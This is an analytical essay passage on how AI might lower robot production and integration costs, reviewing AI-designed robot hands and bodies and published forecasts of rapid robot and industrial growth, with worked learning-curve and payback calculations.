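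| Doublings since AI took over | Cost left with human engineers | Cost left with ten times the trials | Cost left with a simplified design (γd* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 45% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

With ten times the trials, the first doubling cuts cost by 55% and the fifth by only 21%. A forecaster who saw only the first doubling would think AI had made the curve much steeper. Different slopes at different carmakers would therefore not settle the argument unless the data covered many doublings.

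AI might also lower the fixed part of a robot's cost. In the earlier example, 30% of the cost is fixed and the rest has a 20% learning rate, so ten doublings leave 38% of the original cost. Ten times as many trials would reduce that to 34%. A redesign that halved the fixed part, for instance by replacing an expensive metal, would reduce it to 23%. For a mature robot, finding designs that people had missed could save more than learning faster from each unit.

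The tenfold figure was a guess about superintelligence. In another comment, the author said the essay assumes AI only as capable as top humans. AI at that level would have to get its advantage mostly from doing more work, such as running thousands of tests at once.

### Simulation, planning and installation

Simulation is the most direct way to raise k, because engineers can test a design without building it. In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) searched 2,000 robot-hand designs in about six and a half hours. They tested candidates in 2,048 simulated environments at a time, varying the object, the friction and other conditions. If each physical prototype cost $500, building all 2,000 would have cost $1 million.

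An AI agent can also save effort by running the least demanding tests first. *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a proposed robot hand's contact with the object, then its dynamics, before training a controller for it. When a design fails, the agent changes one group of dimensions and repeats the contact and dynamics checks. It refers trade-offs and conflicting evidence to a person, who chooses the next direction.

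A simulated trial is useful only if the real machine behaves the same way. Fay and colleagues blame failures in the move to real hardware on simulators that oversimplify manufacturing limits, contact between surfaces and other physical properties. Suppose simulation gives ten times as many useful trials for parts that make up half of a robot's cost, and none for the other half. With γd* = 3, total cost falls by 27%, compared with 54% if all parts benefited equally, and even unlimited simulation could cut it by at most half.

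Wear is particularly slow to test. Showing that a robot finger lasts 2,000 working hours takes 83 days of continuous running. A company with 100 test rigs can test 100 fingers at once, but it still waits 83 days for the results. Faster tests at higher loads or temperatures help only if engineers know how the results relate to normal use.

AI could also plan production better. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could monitor work through cameras and microphones, advise workers as they go, and find improvements to whole factories. Based on studies that imply a range of 1.7 to 3.7, it estimates that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and it expects better planning to close much of the gap. Old equipment would hold some firms back. A firm can catch up with the best only once, so this gain too is a level shift.

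For robots, the saving depends on how far up the supply chain productivity rises. Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production cost in 2025, so tripling productivity in its own factory would cut the total by only about 12%. If half of the materials cost pays for suppliers' processing work, tripling the suppliers' productivity too would cut the original total by another 27%. The half is an illustrative guess, but the example shows why AI could reduce costs more in the gear and motor factories than in the robot factory.

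Installation may have more to gain because much of the experience stays with local firms. If copies of the same AI system planned installations around the world, and the owners allowed it to reuse what it learned, each site could benefit from the experience gained at all the others. Suppose 1,000 integrators have equal experience and learn nothing from each other. Pooling their experience would give each of them about ten doublings, which at a 10% learning rate would cut the cost of the work by about 65%.

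That is an upper limit, since integrators already share suppliers, manuals and staff. After the pooling, the cost would again fall by 10% per doubling. Manufacturers may also refuse to let an AI system share knowledge of their production lines with a competitor. A person or a machine would still have to bolt down the robot and run the cables.

### Robot bodies designed by algorithms

Researchers have been building robots from computer-generated designs for more than two decades. Most of the early methods copied evolution, trying thousands or millions of random variations in simulation. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that needed only ten attempts and less than 30 seconds on a laptop. It calculated how each part of a simulated body affected the robot's speed, then changed the shape and muscles together. Starting from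 a random block that barely moved, it produced a robot with legs that walked at half a body length per second in the simulation.

They built that design as a small silicone robot driven by pumped air. It moved significantly farther than one built from the random starting design, but they did not compare it with a human-designed robot. People also did a lot of the work. They printed moulds, cast and glued the two halves, and added stiffeners so that the air muscles would expand in the right direction. They dusted the robot and the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator, and ran it between two rails to keep it straight.

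Two years later, algorithm-designed robots were walking outdoors. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) started with a module that people had designed. It was a ball containing a motor, battery and computer, with a rod on either side. An algorithm searched for good ways to bolt up to five of these modules together. The researchers built three of its designs and one of their own, and all four crossed grass, gravel, sand and mud without retraining.

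The algorithm's designs did not clearly beat the hand-designed body. The hand-designed body did best on sand and hard ground, while the algorithm's three-module design sometimes flipped over on slippery leaves and had to right itself. Yu and colleagues say the most agile conventional robots may still outmanoeuvre all of these robots. A person assembled each body with screws, and a remote computer ran the controller over WiFi.

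*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (November 2026) describes a similar project that went further in testing. Its four-legged robot has modular legs and adjustable springy knees. Two versions with different leg proportions but the same controller walked through gravel, tall grass and forest debris. In a separate trial, the robot walked for 17 minutes without a fall or a reset. That is good for a research prototype, but a robot with a working life of 2,000 hours would have to run about 7,000 times as long. The paper lists practical design constraints among the things still to add.

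Hands are a more important test, since they may be what most holds humanoids back. Fay and colleagues built four hands that their search produced, using 3D-printed links and standard motors, and rotated 18 unfamiliar objects with them. Designing, training, building and starting up a new hand took under 24 hours. People designed the modules and rules the search used, and they still assembled each hand and tuned its motor controllers.

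*Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) used more than four million frames of human thumb and index finger movements to search for a two-fingered hand that could reproduce them. A desktop printer made the structure in one piece, joints included, so people only had to remove the supports and attach the motors. The hand could pinch and lift a paper-thin napkin under remote control.

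Each of these hand projects compared its design with hands that people had designed:

| Test | AI-designed hand | Human-designed hand |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of rotating an object in simulation (Fay and colleagues) | 3.3 radians per second | LEAP hand: 0.47 |
| Average fingertip error on recorded human movements (*Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations*) | 0.24 mm | XHand: 7.40 mm; Inspire Hand: 31.17 mm |
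| Success at manipulating a six-sided prism (Wang and colleagues) | 45.6% | LEAP hand: 37.3% |
| Success at manipulating a cylinder (Wang and colleagues) | 70.8% | LEAP hand: 51.6% |

The largest gaps come from the least fair comparisons. Fay's team picked the best of 2,000 designs for this one task, while the LEAP hand used its standard training program on a single cube. The fingertip test used recordings that had shaped the generated hand but not the two commercial hands. Wang and colleagues trained both hands under matched conditions, so the smaller gains they found are probably the better guide to what AI design adds now.

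Language models have begun to do some of this work from written instructions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, combined a language model with physical simulation and human feedback to design continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle. They built three, and all completed their task. *PneuGen* (2026), which describes an AI agent for designing air-powered soft robots, criticises this method for training a new controller for every candidate, because a good body can get a bad score if the training goes badly. *PneuGen* also notes that earlier language-model methods mostly produced simple or flat designs.

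These experiments show that AI can design working robot bodies quickly, and sometimes better ones than people have designed for the same task, but they provide almost no evidence about cost. The algorithms selected designs for speed, efficiency, accuracy or success at a task, and none of the four with published scoring rules included a price. Matthews and colleagues came closest, by penalising unnecessary material in some of their simulations. Each team built only a handful of robots, so there is no production record from which to calculate a learning rate, and a 3D-printed prototype is a poor guide to the factory price of the ten-thousandth copy.

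Faster design saves engineering time, but that saving matters mainly for robots produced in small numbers. If AI reduced the cost of designing a robot from $10 million to $100,000, it would save $990 per robot in a production run of 10,000 and about $10 per robot in a run of a million.

### Too many models

Cheap design could raise production costs by leading companies to make a different robot for every customer. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Suppose they had all been one model, whose cost fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If manufacturers had instead made 100 robots of each of 160 models, with no shared parts or experience, each model would be more than seven doublings behind and each robot would cost about five times as much.

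If standard motors, batteries and chips made up 80% of a robot's cost, and only the other 20% differed between models, the robot would cost about 80% more instead of five times as much. Tooling makes small production runs even more expensive, because a $50,000 mould adds $500 to the cost of each robot in a run of 100, but only about $3 in a run of 16,000.

Specialised designs can still be worthwhile because they leave out what a task doesn't need. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* also produced hands with three motors instead of six, one for twisting off a lid and another for inserting a key. A learned search program found such designs in about 30 minutes, and they were better than what conventional search found in five hours. Suppose a specialised hand costs half as much as a general one at the same volume. At a 20% learning rate, the saving disappears if nine or more specialised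 models split that volume. A factory would also have to swap hands or buy another robot whenever the task changed.

A 3D printer needs no mould and makes a new shape as easily as an old one, so a small production run costs little extra. But the cost per part falls less with volume in printing than in moulding, so printing suits a market with many models better than one with a few very popular ones.

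Yu and colleagues' legged robots could offer variety without small production runs. Two of their modules fit together in 435 ways, and five can make hundreds of billions of different bodies. A company that sold 16,000 five-module robots in 160 shapes would still make 80,000 identical modules. The buyer pays for extra hardware to get this flexibility, because every module carries its own motor, battery and computer, even one that only serves as part of the backbone.

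AI may also be too good at handling complicated designs. Human engineers divide a machine into separate parts partly because they can't keep track of every interaction at once. An algorithm has less need to do this and can improve a design by changing everything together. When Matthews and colleagues let their algorithm change both the shape and the muscles, the simulated robots averaged 0.45 body lengths per second, compared with 0.31 when the muscles were fixed and 0.08 when the shape was fixed.

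A design optimised in this way can start out better but be harder to improve. Suppose an AI offers a company two robot designs. One has fixed interfaces and γd* = 3. The other is 30% cheaper at first, but its parts depend on each other more, so γd* = 5. The second robot loses its price advantage after about four doublings of cumulative production, and after ten it costs 76% more than the first. A company that has already built 1,000 robots would reach the crossover at about 15,000. It might still choose the second design if it needed the lower initial price to sell the next thousand.

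## Published forecasts of rapid robot growth

AI-designed robots are so far only laboratory prototypes. Several forecasters have asked how fast robots could spread if AI could also run the factories, operate the robots and use them to build more. One thinks production could reach a billion robots a year within about five years. Two economists, by contrast, expect faster automation of all kinds to add only 4% to output by 2040.

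### How soon the number of robots could double

In May 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note by Davidson and Hadshar. They measure growth by the robot doubling time, which is how long the number of working robots takes to double. They count any other machine that AI could direct as a robot. The latest doubling took six years. Using two methods, they estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's hardware and plentiful AI to control it.

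One method estimates how long factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake), which implies a doubling time of about two years. Construction delays and labour costs would lengthen this, while running factories day and night would shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut it by a further factor of two to four.

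The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of building the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, a new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and this part of the price would rise tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years to allow for this and for the expense of building quickly, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers.

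They trust the factory method more. Both methods assume robots can already do everything a manual worker does. The note's conclusion is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix, which points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. If the cost of a robot halves, the same resources make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. To estimate how soon this would happen, the note lists how many times production had to double in other sectors before costs halved. The last column of the table below shows these figures converted into learning rates.

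| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots, from ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. But their table includes no case of rising costs. Even the worst energy technology in it gets steadily cheaper, and it has no row for construction or mining. The figures for the whole economy, chips and agriculture come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which measured research effort rather than production. The only figure for robots comes from ARK, whose price forecast for 2025 was far too low.

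The learning rate makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each later one gets faster or slower in proportion to the robot's cost. The number of robots would then grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) in the following times:

| Learning rate | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 21% | 4.4 |
| 13% | 5.8 |
| 0% | 10 |
| −10% | 16 |

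These times assume that factories, mines and power plants get cheaper along with the robots. If half the equipment needed to make robots stayed at its present cost, the 21% case would take 7.2 years instead of 4.4. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a worse cost curve and no substitute could hold back the rest.

### A billion robots a year

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), started from a humanoid that cost about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $10,000. Because a humanoid uses only about a tenth of the materials in a car, he thought it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if precise motors and joints stayed hard to make. But weight is a poor guide to cost, since Unitree's small G1 contains about $9,000 of parts.

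A $10,000 robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd's allowance for maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. He estimated that running the AI would cost up to $10 an hour at first, about 12 times as much as the robot and its maintenance. He expected AI to become three times as efficient each year, which would bring this cost below 2 cents an hour after six years.

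Todd based his estimate of production speed on the car industry, which makes about 90 million vehicles a year weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce roughly 840 million a year. He concluded that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year within five years. Without those factories, production would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion if it doubled annually, though he guessed that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times as fast.

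A reader with a manufacturing background replied that the flow of parts limits production more often than the factory does, and that robots need much finer tolerances than cars. The reader compared the robots to surgical robots and chip-making machines, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That timeline looks too pessimistic now that one Chinese line can finish a humanoid every ten minutes, but the point about parts is sound.

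Epoch AI found that a humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force, and that the world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A surge in demand might raise that output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Even a 30-fold increase would supply only 15 million humanoids a year, less than 2% of Todd's billion.

Factories are easier to build. Epoch AI estimates that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Plants of that size take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates assume that people run the factories.

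Todd also cited the conversion of car factories during the Second World War. Epoch AI found that American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the war, compared with 2.6-fold before the surge. At the wartime rate, humanoid shipments would take about six and a half years to grow from their late-2026 pace of 64,000 a year to a billion a year.

In the LessWrong comments on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one reader guessed that robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Output would have to double every 26 days from its present rate. Factories of the present kind can't be built that fast, so the guess depends on a new way of manufacturing.

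### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder asked how fast the whole economy could grow, including the steel, electricity and machine tools that robot factories need. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to correctly project, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

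Binder's detailed calculations are in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses 398 of the industries. If people consume nothing and firms reinvest everything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. The matrix A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow steadily.

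With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − A − D)/B. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs (A), wears out 5 cents of equipment (D) and needs 75 cents of equipment in place (B). The growth rate is then 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly. More factories would be useless without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than reinvesting it.

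In the full model, with $30,000 robots, output doubles every 1.2 years at current factory hours and every 0.88 years if factories run around the clock with realistic downtime. Construction delays, worse ores and more expensive energy lengthen the round-the-clock figure to 1.2 years. Binder estimates that output would double about every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

These rates apply only once the economy consists mostly of heavy industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the transition to that economy, using a simpler model with 71 industries. In that model, machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes 4.3 years to double at present working hours, or 2.4 years around the clock. With half-year construction delays and half of output going to consumption, the doubling takes 4.3 years even around the clock, and the next takes another 2.3.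 If factories run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

The model assumes a single planner who knows what every industry will need for years ahead. Real investors would sometimes build the wrong plants, or wait to see what others did. Still, growth may be rapid even if investors start small. In a simpler calculation, output doubles in about five years if they put 13% of GDP into self-reproducing factories, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

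Growth could also be faster than in the main estimate. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if firms drop offices and other things that only human workers need, manage every plant well and return to some older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which would help if robot labour were cheap. This estimate assumes that regulation takes no time.

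### Whether the price of a robot matters

Binder makes the strongest argument that robot costs hardly matter. Robots and chips are such a small part of a fully automated economy, he writes, that a tenfold increase in their cost "would not impact the growth rate significantly". *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the doubling times in years:

| Factory hours | Robots and computing free | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
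|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Around the clock | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |

The effect is bigger than Binder's article suggests. At present hours, the tenfold increase cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year. After ten years, the economy would have grown about 27-fold instead of 270-fold, though that is still far faster than any economy has grown before.

Robot costs have a limited effect because each robot replaces so much labour. In the model, a $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees who cost $70,000 a year each. On those figures, a factory with $80 million of buildings and machines that pays its manual workers $20 million a year could replace them with about $2 million of robots. A tenfold increase in robot prices would bring that to $21 million, raising the factory's total capital by less than a quarter.

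The doubling times also rise almost linearly with cost. At present working hours, each additional $30,000 on the price of a robot, with computing costs rising in proportion, adds about five weeks. So once capable robots cost $30,000, making them cheaper would do little to speed up the growth of a fully automated economy, because even making them free would shorten the doubling time by only about five weeks.

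Binder's six-week payback leaves out integration, repairs and supervision, which the first buyers must also pay for. Suppose an early buyer pays workers $30 an hour. A robot that works two shifts at half human speed would save this buyer $60,000 a year in wages, against $60,000 for integration and $10,000 a year for maintenance and supervision.

| Price of the robot | Payback in Binder's case | Payback for the early buyer |
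|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 3 weeks | 18 months |
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 22 months |
| $300,000 | 14 months | 7.2 years |

Few firms would pay $300,000 for a robot that lasted five years. Cutting the price from $30,000 to $15,000 would shorten the early buyer's payback period by only about four months, because integration would still cost $60,000.

In a preliminary paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation is gradual, firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The first firm to switch therefore gains almost nothing, and a small increase in cost can make it wait. Delay also slows the fall in costs along the experience curve, because cumulative production grows more slowly. Binder's growth rate applies after this stage.

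### Costs outside the machine

The model includes the costs of robot bodies, computing and electricity for each industry, but has no separate cost for integration. If integration raised the installed cost to three to five times the robot's price, as several estimates suggest, the doubling time would lengthen by at most 10 to 20 weeks. Integration costs therefore don't undermine the argument for a fully automated economy, even if AI does nothing to reduce them.

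The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will remove most of this cost anyway. A process that worked 99.9% of the time would be good enough if the AI could handle the exceptions. Installation and repair would be harder to automate, because each breakdown is different and technicians often work in cramped spaces.

About a third of the tasks in the industries such an economy needs require movement and dexterity, according to the same analysis. Maintenance and repair jobs account for 18% of this manual work, or about 6% of all tasks. Binder argues that a few missing tasks would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is right in principle, but a former warehouse worker can't repair a high-voltage transformer without training.

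Power and construction costs matter more than integration. The next table shows how some of these costs affect the doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* when factories run around the clock.

| Change to the model | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc need 20 times as much capital | 0.92 |
| Oil and gas production needs five times as much capital | 1.2 |
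| New buildings take two years to come into use | 1.4 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 |
| Solar panels and four-hour batteries replace fossil fuels | 1.5 |

In the model, replacing fossil fuels with solar power slows growth about as much as a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs. Solar does slightly worse than nuclear because the model uses projected 2030 costs and includes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is not nearly enough storage for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The model also holds costs fixed, but solar panels and batteries have become cheaper as production has grown, while a rush to build reactors could repeat the cost escalation of the American nuclear programme.

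### Higher prices during a boom

Robots could become more expensive before becoming cheaper. Binder expects that once advanced AI made robot factories very profitable, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before. Higher wages would make robots more attractive even as their parts became scarce.

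A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested computer memory as an example of such a shortage. Spending on AI is already rising fast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a forecast of $755 billion in capital spending by five firms in 2026, up from $155 billion in 2022.

A similar shortage could hide the experience curve for robots. Materials make up 82% of Unitree's production cost, so a 30% rise in their prices would raise that cost by about 25%. At a learning rate of 20%, one doubling of cumulative production would only cancel that increase. A forecaster might then conclude that robot makers had stopped learning, although the cost would drop again once suppliers had expanded.

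The growth estimates leave out some of these shortages. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the time needed to make a turbine or transformer but not the years a buyer may first spend on a waiting list, because it treats the backlog as temporary. That is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, but the builders of the first robot factories would still have to wait for this equipment.

Robot makers might also keep prices high. In his reply to the LessWrong comments, Todd expected initial profit margins of 90% to 99%. At a 90% margin, a robot that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $100,000. Such profits would attract competitors and pay for new factories, but early buyers would benefit little from falling production costs.

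### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the underlying methods improve. Companies have to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it.

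Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Firms had to discover these changes by trial and error. A factory that simply puts a humanoid at each workstation might also gain little.

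Safety is another limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so companies could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor add that each organisation may have to learn some of the same things separately, because so much knowledge is unwritten or private.

Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They expect automation to speed up growth only slowly over the next 75 years, with output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. In their model, the effect is slow because production needs many different tasks, and the ones that people still do, which they call weak links, limit total output however cheap the others become. They warn that their numbers are likely to change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks have been automated.

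Binder's example of one task in 20 uses much the same logic. If every task is essential and workers can move freely between them, automating half the tasks lets output double, and automating 95% lets it grow 20-fold. The forecasts differ so much mainly because Binder starts after nearly everything has been automated, while Jones and Tonetti model the gradual approach to that point. Jones and Tonetti also measure the whole economy, including services that Binder's robot economy could do without.

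In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals are slow to buy AI systems. But factory workers can't install robots without permission the way doctors can open a chatbot. The group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

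In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker described a company whose robots worked well but were still far from widespread six years later. The speaker wasn't sure why, but suggested that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that profit margins were thin. The speaker also expected the robotaxi company Waymo to need years to expand, partly because factories take time to build.

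*The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes Waymo's slow growth largely to having to map each new city and write custom software for it, which a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need. But a shortage of cars could also limit Waymo's growth, even if advanced AI removed the software work.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a different criticism, that forecasts of very fast progress in robotics don't specify what AI would have to solve. Binder partly answers this for factory work by breaking it into tasks and finding machines that already do most of the physical steps. The main exception is routing loose cables. For construction, he relies on a general judgement that the work is coarse enough for machines, and says he has not assessed it task by task.

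Binder accepts that slow adoption and regulation would delay the boom, but calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. He also argues that no country could prevent the boom for long, because others would allow the robots and become much richer. The delay still matters for any forecast tied to a date. If output doubled every year, an economy that started five years late would be one thirty-second the size of one that started on time. Binder makes the same point about military power, where a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

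The slow-adoption argument is weakest for new factories. A company that designs a plant for robots from the start has no old layout to change and no existing staff to retrain, and it can keep the public out. Electrification similarly became productive once owners built factories to suit it. Hospitals, building sites and homes are harder to redesign around robots, and a robot's mistake there could injure the people around it.

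## A worked forecast of cost and spread

The published forecasts rest on different assumptions about how fast production will grow and how much cost lies outside the robot. A small model can vary these separately. It gives the robot its own learning rate, and integration and approval another:

installed cost after n doublings = M × (1 − a)^n + I × (1 − b)^n

Here M is the robot's starting price, I is the starting cost of integration and approval, a and b are their respective learning rates, and n is the number of times cumulative production has doubled.

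### Two learning rates

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot costs $30,000, integration and approval cost $60,000, and the robot has a learning rate of 20%. *The structure of technological learning* tested rates of 15% to 25% for factory-made equipment and 5% to 15% for the rest of a hydrogen plant. After ten doublings, the robot costs about $3,200, whatever happens to integration costs.

| Learning rate for integration and approval | Their cost after ten doublings | Installed cost | Overall learning rate |
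|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11,800 | $15,000 | 16% |
| 10% | $20,900 | $24,100 | 12% |
| 5% | $35,900 | $39,100 | 8% |
| 0% | $60,000 | $63,200 | 3.5% |
| −5% | $97,700 | $101,000 | −1% |

In the bottom row, the installed robot ends up more expensive than it began, although the machine itself has become 89% cheaper. The early data would not show this increase, because installed cost falls from $90,000 to about $84,800 over the first three doublings before it starts to climb. It falls at first because the robot is still a large enough part of the total for its savings to outweigh the rising cost of integration.

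The final installed cost depends much less on the robot's own learning rate than on the learning rate for integration. Raising the robot's rate from 15% to 25%, with integration's rate held at 5%, lowers the cost from $41,800 to $37,600. Raising integration's rate from 5% to 15% lowers it from $39,100 to $15,000.

A one-time saving can also reduce cost more than a better learning rate. If AI planning halved the cost of integration at the start and the learning rate stayed at 5%, installed cost after ten doublings would be $21,200, compared with $24,100 if the rate rose to 10% with no initial cut.

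The table assumes global learning. If learning is local, and a country's installations double five times while world production doubles ten times, the 5% case ends at about $49,600 instead of $39,100.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder's six-week payback assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock as fast as a person. Suppose we make three ordinary adjustments: installation brings the cost to $90,000, the robot works at half human pace, and it runs for 60% of the hours in a week. It then does about 50 hours' worth of human work a week. At $30 an hour that saves about $1,500 a week, so payback takes about 60 weeks, ten times as long as Binder's figure.

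Upkeep and supervision lengthen the payback period further. If upkeep costs $100 a week and one person paid $30 an hour watches ten robots while they run, the weekly saving drops to about $1,110 and the payback period rises to 81 weeks. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. All the values are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Payback with a better value | Payback with a worse value |
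|---|---|---|---|
| Working speed | Half human pace | Human pace: 34 weeks | Quarter pace: 255 weeks |
| Share of the week at work | 60% | 90%: 52 weeks | 30%: 178 weeks |
| Integration and approval | $60,000 | $30,000: 54 weeks | $120,000: 135 weeks |
| Robots per supervisor | 10 | 20: 71 weeks | 5: 111 weeks |
| Price of the robot | $30,000 | $15,000: 68 weeks | $60,000: 108 weeks |
| Upkeep | $100 a week | $50: 78 weeks | $200: 89 weeks |

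The robot's working speed matters most. Ten doublings of production would shorten payback from 81 weeks to 35 if integration costs fell 5% with each doubling. Software that brought the robot up to human pace would shorten payback by the same amount without any fall in cost. Robots could therefore become a good investment quite suddenly, well before their manufacturers have gained much experience.

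At half human pace, a robot produces $15 worth of work in each hour it runs. If one person can watch only two robots, supervision also costs $15 an hour per robot, so the robot can't pay for itself at any purchase price.

If workers and supervisors earn $10 an hour instead of $30, payback takes nearly six years, so a robot that sells well in Germany may have few buyers in a low-wage country. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI, which would lengthen payback to 99 weeks at $2 per hour of operation. At $10, the upper end of Todd's estimate for the early years, almost all of the saving would disappear.

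### From doublings to years

The model is based on doublings of cumulative production, so a dated forecast needs a growth rate. Lafond and colleagues show that when yearly output grows at a steady rate, cumulative production grows at about the same rate, so the doubling time of yearly output can be used for both.

Production of American military aircraft grew fastest among the cases here. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime statistics, shows factory deliveries rising from 6,028 in 1940 to 95,272 in 1944, which is almost exactly a doubling every year. Ford came fairly close in peacetime. Its car output grew 72-fold between 1908 and 1916, according to The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*. Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type* shows that the American car industry as a whole had grown more slowly in the previous decade.

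Two recent products fall in the same range as early cars. Makers sold about 130,000 electric cars in 2012 (IEA, *Electric cars fend off supply challenges to more than double global sales*, 2022) and more than 20 million in 2025 (IEA, *Global EV Outlook 2026*, 2026). Gartner (2015), a market research firm, counted 1.2 billion smartphone sales in 2014, about ten times as many as in 2007.

Industrial robot installations have grown far more slowly. Factories installed 373,000 robots in 2019, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2020), and just over 600,000 in 2025.

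| Product | Period | Growth in yearly output | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft | 1940–44 | 99% a year | 1.0 years | 10 years |
| Ford cars | 1908–16 | 71% a year | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Electric cars | 2012–25 | 47% a year | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| American cars | 1900–10 | 46% a year | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Smartphones | 2007–14 | 39% a year | 2.1 years | 21 years |
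| Industrial robots | 2019–25 | 8% a year | 8.7 years | 87 years |

The last column is an extrapolation, because yearly output did not double ten times in any of these periods. Electric cars came closest, with a little over seven doublings, but their growth has since slowed. Sales have risen by about 3.5 million a year since 2021. By 2025 that was an increase of only 20%, a rate at which sales double about every four years. Aircraft deliveries more than tripled in 1941 but grew by only 12% in 1944.

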